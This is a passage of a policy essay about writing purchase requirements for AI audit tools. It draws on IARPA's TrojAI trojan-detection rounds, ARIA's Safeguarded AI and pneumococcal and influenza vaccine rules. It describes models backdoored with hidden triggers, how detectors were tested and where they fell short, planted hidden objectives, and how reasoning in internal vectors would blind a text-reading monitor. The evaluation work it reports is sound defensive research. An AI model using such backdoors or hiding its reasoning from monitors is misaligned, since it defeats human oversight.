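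The programme ended in 2021 with a public toolkit. According to XAITK's documentation, one of the toolkit's packages focuses on saliency maps for images, which are heat maps of the parts of a picture that most affected a model's output. DARPA's broad requirement would still make sense for a language model. But without the same problems for every team to solve, a buyer could not have used the results to decide which team had earned a payment.

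TrojAI is the closest precedent for the foundation's function requirement. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and activates with a trigger, such as a phrase or a pattern in an image. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, wanted software that could detect trojans quickly, accurately and robustly before anyone deployed the model. In each test round, teams submitted a detector, and the testers ran it on models the teams had never seen, only some of which contained trojans.

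This requirement stayed in place through a complete change in the leading models. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020 and moved on to language tasks in 2021. Later rounds covered object detection, malware and models that learn by trial and error. The rounds reached large language models in April 2024, after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models.

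Meeting the requirement took the teams significant work in each new domain. Detectors that looked for statistical oddities in the weights did well on small models but got worse as models grew. Methods that searched for the trigger held up better but needed much more computing power. The testers also had to change their scoring and ended up using two measures. One was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trojaned model than to a randomly chosen clean one. An ROC-AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

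A perfect score could be misleading. The April 2024 round included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1. When the testers tried these four on a set that included 12 models with less reliable trojans, the scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. A contract that paid for a perfect score in that round would have paid all four teams. The sample of 12 was small, though, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker trojans lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

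The detectors' performance generally varied little with model architecture but a great deal with how the testers had trained the models and chosen the triggers. The auditing agent in *AuditBench* was similarly sensitive to training. A function requirement should therefore state the range of planted faults the test will cover, as well as the models.

The specification should also define what counts as a clean model. Some of TrojAI's clean models had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit these much like a trigger. Detectors often flagged such models, and these flags counted as false alarms, although a buyer might have wanted the warning.

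IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to cover removing trojans. By the end, the teams had detectors for many kinds of model, but they could not guarantee that they had removed a trojan completely. The requirement still applied to reasoning models, agents and language models with more than about seven billion parameters, but the teams had not tested their tools on any of these. Reese told AFCEA, an American defence association, that the researchers had assumed access to the weights for some of the methods, so an outsider could not use those methods to audit a closed model.

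Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had to rewrite the requirements for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme within about two years of publishing the original thesis in early 2024. The plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees of safety, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, a second would develop the machine learning needed, and a third would apply the results to problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* offered £18 million to a single non-profit for the second part.

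ARIA never made the £18 million award. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for work that would last until the end of 2027, but ARIA stopped the selection close to the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that leading models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities ARIA had meant to pay for would probably soon arrive anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

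ARIA moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. According to the programme page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled its second round of industrial applications in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this proved wrong. The toolkit is still being built. ARIA let the first-round projects run to completion. In one of them, a team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

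These changes only partly fit the table. ARIA dropped the part closest to a method, a specialised AI system for using its tools, and kept the general function of producing mathematical guarantees. But the outcome it had hoped for, a consensus on gatekeepers, also went out of date. Even a very general requirement can fail if it depends on a forecast about politics or the market. ARIA could change course because it had not yet promised the money to anyone. Under an advance purchase commitment, a team that delivered the specialised system in 2027 could have claimed the £18 million even if nobody still needed the system.

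### Panels of judges or measurable criteria

TrojAI could test the function it specified because the testers knew which models had trojans. Nobody has a comparable answer key for alignment, so Delaney doubts that anyone could write detailed technical criteria for an alignment prize. One alternative in the essay is a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees, with high certainty, that someone has solved alignment. But Delaney thinks progress is more likely to come in small steps, and also suggests regular prizes for the best papers.

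A panel has advantages when the models keep changing. It can reject a tool that meets the wording of a contract but is useless, and reward a good tool of a kind nobody foresaw. Before paying for TrojAI's four perfect detectors, a panel could have asked how they did on weaker trojans. One reader of Delaney's essay proposed using juries to reward outcomes directly. For each of ten years, ten successive annual juries would decide who had done most to make things go well in that year, and each would award $10 million, for a total of $1 billion. The later juries would have the benefit of hindsight.

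Delaney also acknowledges the drawbacks. Judging takes up experts' time, and entrants may learn to please the judges instead of doing good work. With an advance purchase commitment, investors also have to predict the verdict years ahead. Suppose a firm has a 50% chance of building a good tool, and a panel would recognise a good tool 60% of the time. The firm's chance of being paid falls from 50% to 30%, and the most it can sensibly spend in pursuit of $200 million falls from $100 million to $60 million. If the judges are close to the buyer, the firm may also fear that they will find a reason not to pay. The Center for Global Development wanted an independent committee to apply a fixed specification so that sponsors could not go back on their promise once a vaccine existed.

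Delaney seems to be right about alignment as a whole. Any pass mark written now would probably measure something other than alignment, and an expert panel is the better of two weak options. Measurable criteria have a much stronger case for an audit tool, because a tester can plant an objective in a model and know the right answer. Experts must still decide which faults to plant, how hard they should be to find and what counts as a clean model. If they decide this before seeing any supplier's results, and the testers then run every tool on hidden models as TrojAI did, the experts have less opportunity to favour one firm. Suppliers could also estimate their chances from practice rounds, which they could not do if a panel judged the finished tool.

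## The serotype rule in the pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus also changes, though much more slowly than AI models. The designers of the vaccine commitment had to decide in advance which varieties of the bacterium a vaccine should protect against, for about a decade of purchases. They set a pass mark of 60%, measured against a single dataset that they agreed not to update.

### Why the target moves

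A pneumococcus has a capsule of sugar molecules, and differences in the capsule define the serotypes. A conjugate vaccine joins capsule sugars from chosen serotypes to a protein, which helps infants' immune systems respond to the sugars. Gavi's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*, dated December 2008, puts the number of known serotypes at 90. By December 2025 the number had passed 100, according to the review *Toward Universal Protection*. In 2008, only about ten or eleven serotypes caused more than 70% of children's invasive infections (infections in a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood) in every region.

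The mix of serotypes differs from place to place. Serotype 5 caused 10.7% of young children's invasive disease in Africa but only 0.4% in North America, according to *Pneumococcal Regional Serotype Distribution for Pneumococcal AMC TPP* (GAVI's PneumoADIP, 2008), by a team at Johns Hopkins University. The mix also changes over time, and serotype 1 can cause large outbreaks of meningitis in Africa.

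Vaccination also changes which serotypes are common. Most children carry pneumococci in the nose and throat without falling ill. In one American study, 79 of 82 children had carried at least one serotype by their second birthday. A conjugate vaccine makes the serotypes it targets rarer in the nose and throat, but others take their place, so about as many children carry the bacterium as before. This is called serotype replacement, and the replacement serotypes can also cause disease.

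Some evidence of this already existed in 2008. In a Finnish trial, vaccinated children had 33% more ear infections from serotypes outside the vaccine. In the United States, invasive disease in young children had fallen by 75% after vaccination began, but in Utah, where other serotypes increased, the overall fall was only 27%. In its document, Gavi judged that replacement had so far made little difference to the vaccine's effectiveness, and did not expect it to increase total disease. The designers therefore knew that the mix of serotypes causing disease would change, and that the vaccines they paid for would contribute to the change.

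### What the rule required

To qualify, a vaccine had to contain serotypes 1, 5 and 14, and its serotypes had to account for at least 60% of invasive disease isolates from young children in the target region. An isolate is a culture of the bacterium that a laboratory has grown from a patient's sample.

The rule fixed part of the vaccine's design by naming three serotypes, and left manufacturers free to choose the others as long as the vaccine met the 60% requirement. The designers chose serotype 14 because it was the most common among young children in every region, and 1 and 5 because they were common in Africa and Asia, where pneumococcus caused the most disease.

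Anyone could check a vaccine by adding up figures from PneumoADIP's table of regional shares. The vaccine then on sale covered serotypes 4, 6B, 9V, 14, 18C, 19F and 23F. In Africa, their shares come to

2.3 + 8.5 + 2.2 + 13.0 + 1.4 + 5.4 + 6.5 = 39.3%

In Asia the total is 48.0%. Counting protection against the related serotype 6A, which the vaccine did not contain, would raise the totals to 49% and 52%, still below the 60% pass mark. The vaccine also lacked serotypes 1 and 5, so it would have failed even in a region where it reached 60%.

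The older vaccine was still a good one. Its serotypes were the ones that most often caused invasive disease in young North American children, and it covered 82% of that disease there. WHO's advisers had recommended it for poor countries with a lot of pneumococcal disease. But the commitment was meant to pay for a vaccine better suited to those countries, and the rule excluded the older one without naming it.

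### Where the 60% came from

The designers based the pass mark on a trial in The Gambia of a vaccine with nine serotypes, because they wanted any vaccine they subsidised to do about as well. That vaccine reduced invasive disease from all serotypes by 50% and deaths from any cause by 16%, preventing 7.4 deaths for every 1,000 vaccinated children. An economic study had used the trial's results to estimate the benefits of vaccination in 72 poor countries, and found that at $5 a dose the vaccine would be very good value in 68 of them.

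They reasoned that a vaccine's effect on all invasive disease is its serotype coverage multiplied by its efficacy, meaning the proportion of disease from those serotypes that it prevents:

fall in disease = coverage × efficacy

At 88% efficacy, a 50% fall requires 57% coverage (0.50 / 0.88). The designers rounded this up to 60%, which gives an expected fall of 53%.

The 88% efficacy figure is uncertain. It matches the pooled result of four trials in a Cochrane review, *Pneumococcal conjugate vaccines for preventing vaccine-type invasive pneumococcal disease and pneumonia* (2004), which gave a 95% confidence interval of 73% to 94%. Across that range, the serotype coverage needed for a 50% fall in disease runs from 53% to 68%. In the Gambian trial, efficacy against the vaccine's serotypes was 77%, according to Gavi's summary of the results. At that efficacy, the required coverage is 65%, and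 a vaccine at the 60% minimum would reduce disease by 46%.

The formula also assumes that disease from other serotypes stays the same. This was a reasonable simplification for one trial, in which most people nearby were unvaccinated, but it is less reasonable for a country that vaccinates its infants every year.

The designers also had practical reasons for choosing 60%. A few serotypes cause a large share of disease, and each additional one adds less. In Asia, it took seven serotypes to cover more than 60% of disease, eleven to pass 70% and eighteen to pass 80%. Every extra serotype makes a vaccine harder to manufacture, so a higher threshold would have left fewer firms able to compete. Gavi wanted requirements that were demanding but realistic, and that developers could measure for themselves.

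It published a more ambitious set of desirable features alongside the minimum, and strongly encouraged manufacturers to consider replacement when choosing serotypes. But a firm that ignored this advice could still qualify.

### The frozen data

The expert committee wrote the rule in September 2007 using the first version of the Global Serotype Project, PneumoADIP's analysis of which serotypes caused disease in each region. The committee asked for the final pass-or-fail calculations to use a second version, with more data and better methods. WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2007) came out that November, about a year before the second version was ready.

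PneumoADIP delivered the new analysis on 3 November 2008, and the committee responsible for approving the profile held a conference call the same day. Gavi's *AMC Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Meeting* (2008) records that the members agreed to replace the first version with the second but postponed approval. They wanted WHO to examine how far the results depended on the statistical model's assumptions and to update the supporting text. According to Gavi's summary of the 11 December call, they approved the profile that day after PneumoADIP briefed them.

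The 60% figure and the three named serotypes stayed the same, but the data behind them were replaced. The new data came late, but before the commitment began in 2009, and the committee had planned the replacement for more than a year.

For as long as the commitment lasted, the second version of the data would determine whether a vaccine qualified. PneumoADIP could publish later updates to help countries choose vaccines and forecast demand, but these would not change the requirements for suppliers. A vaccine that passed on the 2008 figures for its region would remain eligible even if a country had reliable local data showing a poor match.

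The freeze protected suppliers from changes in the evidence as well as changes in the disease. The project combined 169 studies from 70 countries, with 60,090 isolates collected from 1980 onwards. Its data had large gaps, with 216 isolates from India, 236 from China, and none from Indonesia or Nigeria. In Africa, the estimated shares of ten serotypes were particularly sensitive to which studies the analysts included. A new study from one large hospital could therefore have changed the figures even if the bacteria had not changed.

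GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had a ten-serotype vaccine in late-stage trials that covered 62.5% of disease in Africa, without credit for related serotypes. Serotype 5 contributed 10.7 percentage points of that, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 13.8. If the true figure had been at the bottom of the interval and everything else had stayed the same, the total would have been about 59%, below the pass mark. If eligibility had been recalculated with each new estimate, GSK could have built a factory for an eligible vaccine and later found that it no longer qualified.

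The analysts also accepted a bias that favoured the buyer. Their method slightly underestimated the disease caused by common serotypes and overestimated the disease caused by rare ones, so a vaccine made up of common serotypes probably covered more disease than its official total. This gave a small safety margin but did not protect against replacement.

The eligibility test was fixed, but passing it did not guarantee a supplier any sales. Donors subsidised only doses that countries asked for, and health ministries could use the latest data to choose between eligible vaccines.

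Other parts of the profile could change. For example, the vaccine's ability to produce antibodies had to meet WHO's 2005 guidance and any later guidance. The assessment committee could also relax the profile's requirements, but not tighten them.

### Credit for related serotypes

A vaccine sometimes protects against a serotype it does not contain, because that serotype's capsule is similar to the capsule of one it does contain. The rule allowed manufacturers to count these cross-reactive serotypes towards the 60%, but only with evidence that protection was highly likely.

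This credit for cross-protection could decide whether a vaccine qualified. By the 2008 figures, a vaccine with only serotypes 1, 5, 6B, 14, 19F and 23F would cover 56% of disease in Africa and 57% in Asia, and fail in both. Credit for 6A would raise its coverage to 65% and 61%, enough to pass. A firm that could prove cross-protection would have one fewer serotype to manufacture.

There was good evidence that a vaccine containing 6B also protected against 6A. Disease from 6A had fallen in the United States after children began receiving the seven-serotype vaccine, which contained 6B, and a large American study comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children found that the vaccine protected against 6A. The same study found no protection against 19A, even though the vaccine contained 19F. Giving automatic credit for serotypes with similar names would therefore have been a mistake.

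Later data supported the distinction. The largest study of the second-generation vaccines is by Bennett, Deloria Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Global impact of ten-valent and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccines*. It found that 6A disease in young children fell by 83% to 99% within six years, including in places that used GSK's vaccine, which contains 6B but not 6A. In the same places, disease from 19A increased. (One study in Kenya found no fall in the number of children carrying 6A after five years of GSK's vaccine, so the effect may not be the same everywhere.)

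### Vaccines that do not use the capsule

Some researchers were working on vaccines made from proteins that many serotypes share. If one of these vaccines worked, a list of capsule types would be a poor way to judge it. Such a vaccine could in principle earn the subsidy, but WHO noted in 2007 that several of the requirements would need to be adapted.

Nobody wrote the adapted requirements at the start. Only one protein vaccine had been through even an early safety trial, and that trial was in adults. It was also unclear how a developer would show that a protein vaccine worked as well as a licensed conjugate vaccine. Gavi's document said that the health benefit should be at least equal to that of a conjugate vaccine, and Gavi left the detailed criteria until candidates were further along.

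This kept the commitment open to a better technology, but it gave protein firms much less certainty than conjugate firms. GSK could calculate its coverage from a table, while a protein developer would have had to ask investors to trust that a committee would later set a reasonable test. The provision has had little chance to be tested because protein vaccines have developed slowly. Secure PCV's *What's new in pneumococcal disease control?* (2026), a report by a network of vaccine scientists, mentions a protein-based candidate from Virometix that could eventually protect against all serotypes. It was still in early trials in April 2026.

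### The vaccines that qualified

Two vaccines qualified near the start, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Serotypes Causing Invasive Pneumococcal Disease among Children Under Five* (Johnson, Deloria-Knoll and colleagues, 2010), the published account of the Global Serotype Project. GSK's vaccine added serotypes 1, 5 and 7F to the original seven. Pfizer's thirteen-serotype vaccine included those ten and 3, 6A and 19A.

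The third vaccine of the commitment's first decade came from the Serum Institute of India. In 2019 WHO prequalified it, which means WHO approved its quality for purchase by international agencies. It has ten serotypes, like GSK's, but includes 6A and 19A instead of 4 and 18C.

The table adds up each vaccine's coverage from the frozen 2008 figures, with credit for 6A where a vaccine contains only 6B.

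| Vaccine | Africa | Asia | Latin America and the Caribbean | Has 1, 5 and 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, seven serotypes | 49% | 52% | 58% | Only 14 |
| GSK, ten serotypes | 72% | 70% | 77% | Yes |
| Pfizer, thirteen serotypes | 77% | 74% | 82% | Yes |
| Serum Institute, ten serotypes | 72% | 68% | 74% | Yes |

By these figures, the Serum Institute gained nothing under the rule from its different choice of serotypes. The two it left out were fairly rare in Africa and Asia, but 19A was rare there too, and GSK's vaccine already received credit for 6A. By the time the Serum Institute's vaccine arrived, however, 19A had become much more important.

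Its vaccine is also the cheapest, at $2 a dose. Secure PCV lists nine low- and middle-income countries that use it, including India and Kenya.

### How the serotypes have changed since

The best figures on replacement come from PSERENADE, a WHO-commissioned project that pooled disease surveillance from around the world. Bennett and colleagues used its data from 47 sites in 30 countries to compare disease before a country used any conjugate vaccine with disease six years after it introduced GSK's or Pfizer's vaccine.

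Among children under five, invasive disease from all serotypes fell by 58% to 74%, with no clear difference between the two vaccines. Disease from the ten serotypes in both vaccines fell by 96% to 99%. Disease from serotypes in neither vaccine rose to between 2.3 and 3.3 times its earlier level, but the total still fell because these serotypes had previously caused only a small share of children's disease.

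Serotype 19A shows the clearest difference between the products. At sites using Pfizer's vaccine, which contains it, 19A disease in young children fell by 61% to 79%. At sites using GSK's, it rose to between 1.6 and 2.3 times its earlier level.

*Serotype distribution of remaining invasive pneumococcal disease* (Garcia Quesada, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) used the project's data to identify which serotypes caused the disease that remained, mostly between 2015 and 2018. In young children, serotype 19A caused 30.6% of it at GSK sites and 6.5% at Pfizer sites. Serotype 3 caused 8% to 10% at both, even though Pfizer's vaccine contains it, and Bennett and colleagues found no consistent effect on it from either product. The 60% rule gave full credit for any serotype in the vaccine, so serotype 3 counted towards Pfizer's total, but it added only about one percentage point in Africa and Asia,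 too little to affect eligibility.

Recent reports suggest that the mix of serotypes is still changing, but not in the same way everywhere. *Impact of sequential pediatric pneumococcal conjugate vaccination (PCV10/PCV13/PCV10) on serotype distribution* (April 2026) reports that in Serbia, older vaccine serotypes such as 14 and 19F have become very rare in invasive disease, while 10A, 11A, 15B, 16F and 23B have spread. In *Serotype distribution of invasive Pneumococcal disease in a tertiary children's hospital*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the leading causes at a children's hospital in Vietnam between 2019 and 2022 were still 6A or 6B, 19A, 23F, 19F and 14, all of which are on the old lists. Secure PCV reports the same pattern more generally, with the thirteen serotypes in Pfizer's vaccine still common where few children are vaccinated and other serotypes increasing where most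 are.

### Whether the freeze did harm

If the rule had instead recalculated coverage every few years from the latest cases, it could have disqualified both vaccines because they worked. Garcia Quesada and colleagues found that the ten serotypes in GSK's vaccine caused only 10% of the remaining disease in young children at sites that used it. At sites that used Pfizer's vaccine, its thirteen serotypes caused 26%. Both figures are far below the required 60%, yet the old serotypes would probably have returned if countries had stopped using the vaccines.

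A fair update would have to be based on the share of disease that a vaccine's serotypes would cause if nobody were vaccinated. Researchers can only estimate this share, and the estimate becomes less certain as more years pass since vaccination began, so it would be an awkward basis for deciding whether a firm gets paid. Bennett and colleagues, for example, extended each site's earlier trend for three years and then assumed that it levelled off, and they acknowledge that three years may be too long or too short for some sites.

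If using the frozen data did harm, it was probably by leaving serotype 19A optional. In the 2008 figures, 19A accounted for 3.9% of disease in Africa and 2.6% in Asia, so a vaccine without it lost very little coverage. With the later figures, the designers might have made it compulsory. But total disease in young children fell about as much with GSK's vaccine as with Pfizer's. Among people aged 65 and over, it fell 4% to 14% at GSK sites and 25% to 29% at Pfizer sites, though the sites differed in too many other ways to be sure that the vaccine was the reason.

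Countries could also avoid the problem by choosing a different eligible vaccine. Secure PCV lists 25 Gavi-supported countries whose vaccination rates are high enough for them to consider giving fewer doses. Of these, 21 use Pfizer's vaccine, two use GSK's and two use the Serum Institute's. Serotypes, price and supply will all have influenced these choices, but the frozen rule did not prevent countries from favouring broader coverage.

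A vaccine that only just met the minimum might not have reduced disease enough. Suppose a vaccine covered exactly 60% of disease and prevented 97% of that, and disease from all other serotypes doubled. Total disease would fall by 58 points and rise by 40, for a net fall of 18%, far short of the 50% the designers wanted. With 90% coverage and the same doubling, the net fall would be 77%. The comparison may be too harsh on the narrower vaccine, which would leave less room for other serotypes to spread. But replacement clearly does more damage when a vaccine covers less disease, and the designers' formula did not account for replacement.

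No supplier delivered such a vaccine. All three vaccines supplied had at least ten serotypes and covered at least 68% of disease in Africa and Asia by the 2008 figures. GSK and Pfizer were also selling to rich countries, where a six-serotype vaccine would have struggled to compete with the existing seven-serotype one. The minimum therefore seems to have stayed adequate partly because suppliers had other reasons to exceed it.

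The evidence is weakest for the countries the commitment was meant to help. Most of the 47 sites in Bennett and colleagues' study were in rich countries, and only five were in countries eligible for Gavi's support. Secure PCV says that disease has generally fallen by only 20% to 40% in Africa and Asia, which it attributes to differences in vaccination rates, health systems and the amount of disease. It also reports that pneumococcal deaths among children under five fell from 688,000 in 2000 to 211,000 in 2023, though not all of this decline was due to vaccines. On balance, the freeze probably did little harm, and it gave suppliers a test they could plan for.

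### A serotype rule for AI models

The foundation could write a similar rule for its audit tool. It might require the tool to work on models that account for at least 60% of AI use on a reference date, including models from three named families. Suppliers would know the pass mark from the start and could leave out models that were rarely used or unusually difficult to audit.

Giving credit based on evidence would also work well for AI safety tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model worked on the chat version for some models but not others, much as the seven-serotype vaccine protected against 6A but not 19A. A supplier should therefore have to test its tool on a related model before counting that model as covered.

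Recalculating coverage would cause the same problem for audit tools. If a tool is good at finding one kind of hidden objective, developers will remove the objectives it finds, and the faults that remain will mostly be ones it misses. A tester who judged the tool only on those remaining faults would conclude that it was useless. The foundation should instead compare models audited with the tool against similar models audited without it, or test the tool on a fixed set of planted faults.

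But the frozen list of AI models would age much faster than a list of serotypes. Serotypes 1, 5 and 14 caused 35% of young children's invasive disease in Africa, according to the 2008 figures, and a vaccine that protects against them is still useful there. If the foundation had frozen its list of models in early 2024, a supplier delivering today could earn credit for the Claude 3 models, which Anthropic has since retired. A list of model families would last longer, but a tool that worked on one member of a family might still fail on the next.

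Measuring the use of each AI model is also harder than counting cases of each serotype. A laboratory can identify the serotype in a blood sample without a vaccine company's permission, and researchers in 70 countries shared their results. AI companies know how much people use each of their models, but outsiders mostly have to estimate it. A rule based on kinds of hidden objectives instead of models would have a similar problem. Nobody knows how often each kind occurs in real models, so nobody could say which ones make up 60% of the total, even though a tester can list different kinds and plant them.

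The two cases differ most in what can appear from outside the list. The 2008 analysis estimated shares for 21 serotypes and grouped the rest as "all others", at 16% of disease in Africa and 18% in Asia. Even a newly discovered serotype was still a pneumococcus with a sugar capsule. Researchers identified serotype 6C only in 2007, too late for it to appear in the project's studies, and it later caused about 6% of young children's remaining disease at GSK sites. This reduced the vaccine's benefit but did not make it useless, and manufacturers could consider adding 6C to a later vaccine.

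A new AI architecture could have no share of use on the reference date and most of it three years later. It could also make a tool useless, as reasoning in internal vectors would do to a monitor that reads text. The foundation could not foresee this from any percentage calculated from the old list. The nearest precedent in the vaccine profile is the provision for protein-based vaccines, which left the criteria until later. That was tolerable because the new technology was many years away and the old one still worked. But an audit firm might have only months to find out what its tool now had to do, after it had spent most of its money.

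## Vaccines reformulated as the strains change

Every year, influenza vaccine makers learn what their product must contain only months before they deliver it. An authority names the new strains on a published schedule, and the manufacturers keep the same production process. They can plan without the frozen list of serotypes that pneumococcal suppliers relied on, because they know when the strains will change and what they will have to do about it.

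### The influenza cycle

The cycle starts with surveillance by a worldwide network of laboratories, coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories collect influenza viruses from patients, sequence their genes and test whether antibodies against the current vaccine strains still recognise them. According to WHO (2026), an advisory group reviews these results twice a year, together with data on the spread of the disease and blood tests from vaccinated people, and recommends strains for the next season. It also considers influenza viruses from animals, so that manufacturers can start work on a pandemic vaccine sooner if one is needed.

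The group meets in February to choose strains for the northern winter and in September for the southern one. CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, lists the latest choice, which WHO announced in September 2026. Vaccines grown in eggs should contain viruses resembling A/Missouri/11/2025, A/Darwin/1454/2025 and B/Tokyo/EIS13-175/2025. Vaccines made in other ways use the same first strain but different versions of the other two, partly because some viruses change when grown in eggs. The last number in each name is the year a laboratory collected the virus, so the 2027 vaccine will contain strains from 2025.

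WHO recommends strains, but national regulators decide which ones manufacturers may use, and they usually follow WHO. In the United States, a manufacturer then files a supplement to its existing licence, which is much less work than applying for a new one, and doesn't have to repeat its efficacy trials. Public laboratories supply seed viruses that grow well and reference materials for measuring how much of each strain a dose contains. The manufacturer grows the virus, purifies it, fills the syringes and ships them. The southern season usually starts in April, so all this has to fit into about six months.

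The experts don't have to change a strain at every meeting. The H1N1 component of the northern hemisphere vaccine stayed the same from 2023/24 through 2025/26.

### A strain that changed after the choice

The flu virus can change again in the six months it takes to produce a vaccine. WHO's experts chose the H3N2 strain for the 2025/26 northern winter in February 2025. Laboratories detected a new variant, subclade K, in July, according to *Clinical outcomes during the 2025-2026 and 2024-2025 influenza seasons*. In Gavi's *Everything you need to know about ‘subclade K’ flu*, Antonia Ho of the University of Glasgow says the virus had acquired seven new mutations over the summer. Manufacturers went ahead with the strain chosen in February. If they had started again in July, they would have delivered around January, but the season had begun in some European countries in September.

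The influenza vaccine worked about as well as usual in England in autumn 2025, although laboratory tests suggested it would do badly. In the standard test, researchers infect ferrets with the vaccine strain and measure how well the antibodies in their blood react with the new virus. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* reports a weak reaction to subclade K, but it also reports that the vaccine reduced emergency visits and hospital admissions for influenza by 72% to 75% in people under 18 and by 32% to 39% in adults.

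Results elsewhere were mostly similar. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance*, which covers 19 European countries, puts effectiveness against influenza A at 25% to 45%. In Canada, *Interim 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness estimates with immuno-epidemiological considerations* found about 40% against H3N2 and 30% against H1N1, which was not the main concern. *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China* found a lower figure, 23.5%. All these studies compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones. A vaccine containing subclade K might have been more effective, but none was available to test.

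Human blood gave a better indication than ferret blood. *Seasonal vaccine-induced immunity shows preserved cross-reactivity to H3N2 subclade K in adults* (Wilson, Lerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that antibodies from vaccinated adults still recognised the new variant, contrary to the ferret results. Adults, unlike laboratory ferrets, have usually had influenza several times. This can't be the whole explanation, since effectiveness in England was highest in the young, though most children there receive a nasal spray instead of an injection. The human response also wasn't especially strong. In a study of 76 people described in CIDRAP's *Public Health Alerts*, vaccination raised the share with antibodies against subclade K from 11% to only 39%.

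If a contract had let the buyer reject doses whenever the ferret test showed a mismatch, the buyer could therefore have rejected a vaccine that worked about as well as usual.

### Immunobridging and the 0.35 threshold

Adding a serotype to a pneumococcal vaccine requires more evidence than changing an influenza strain, but it doesn't require a new efficacy trial. Such a trial would need tens of thousands of infants, and once a good vaccine exists it would be wrong to leave half of them unvaccinated. The manufacturer instead uses immunobridging, which means showing that the new component produces an antibody response comparable to one already known to protect.

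For pneumococcal conjugate vaccines, the usual threshold is 0.35 micrograms of antibody per millilitre of serum (μg/ml), measured about a month after an infant's first course of doses. Researchers derived it from three efficacy trials, in northern California, among Native American children and in South Africa. They looked for the concentration c that best fitted this equation:

efficacy = 1 − (share of vaccinated infants below c) / (share of unvaccinated infants below c)

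The trials had a combined efficacy of about 93%, so the share of infants below the threshold antibody concentration should be about 7% as large among the vaccinated as among the unvaccinated. If 90% of unvaccinated infants are below it, for example, about 6.3% of vaccinated infants should be. The concentration that fitted this ratio was 0.35 μg/ml. It is an average across serotypes meant for comparing groups of infants, and it can't be used to tell whether a particular child is protected.

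To get a new vaccine approved, the manufacturer compares the share of infants who reach the threshold with the new vaccine and with the old one. For a serotype in both vaccines, the new one may do slightly worse, but the 95% confidence interval has to rule out a shortfall of 10 percentage points or more. A new serotype has no counterpart in the old vaccine, so the manufacturer compares it with the old serotype that produced the weakest response.

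The method seems to have worked for serotype 19A, which Pfizer added to its thirteen-serotype vaccine. Nearly all infants in the trials reached the threshold for it, and disease from 19A later fell sharply where countries used the vaccine. Serotype 3 is the main exception. In a German trial, 98% of infants reached the threshold for serotype 3, compared with 87% for the weakest serotype in the older vaccine, so it passed easily. It failed in an American trial, where the corresponding figures were 64% and 93%. US regulators approved the vaccine anyway, because the infants' antibodies could help kill the bacterium in laboratory tests. Once the vaccine was in use, Bennett and colleagues found no consistent effect on disease from serotype 3.

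The threshold was probably far too low for serotype 3. Andrews and colleagues estimated from British cases in 2014 that protection against it required an antibody level of 2.83 μg/ml, about eight times the general threshold, although there were too few cases to be precise. One suggested reason is that serotype 3 sheds a lot of its capsule, which binds antibodies before they reach the bacterium. When Merck and Pfizer later tested vaccines with fifteen and twenty serotypes in infants, they chose the weakest old serotype for comparison but excluded serotype 3, against which almost any new component would have passed.

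### What the Covid-19 contracts promised

Governments that bought Covid-19 vaccines in advance also faced a changing virus, but at first they had no established cycle for updating the vaccines. Their contracts dealt with variants in quite different ways, and the published versions omit many of the prices and dates.

Britain signed its contract with Pfizer in October 2020, while the vaccine was still in trials. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's published *Terms and Conditions for the Supply of Centrally Procured Vaccines* (2020) fixes the volume and price. Pfizer could update the draft specification to match whatever the regulator authorised, but any variation to the contract needed both sides' signatures. On those terms, the government could have asked for an adapted vaccine, and Pfizer could have refused or asked for more money. The original order would have stood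 until they agreed on a change. The government could donate surplus doses to countries in need.

Variants were already an obvious problem when the European Commission signed with Novavax in August 2021. The Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* required Novavax to make reasonable efforts to keep its vaccine effective, but only provided that it "may develop" an adapted version. If Novavax developed one and regulators authorised it, member states had a right to buy it, though Novavax determined how many doses were available. Member states could exchange doses they had already ordered for the adapted vaccine, keep the original, or accept a few more deliveries and cancel the rest. If they cancelled, Novavax would refund or credit the deposit on the cancelled doses.

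The Commission also kept most of its order flexible, with only 20 million of the first 100 million doses fixed. For the other 80 million, it could request the original vaccine, the adapted one, a mixture or nothing, and any doses it did not request by a set date lapsed. The contract's definition of the product includes adapted versions, which suggests that the same pricing rules applied to them, but the published contract does not give the price.

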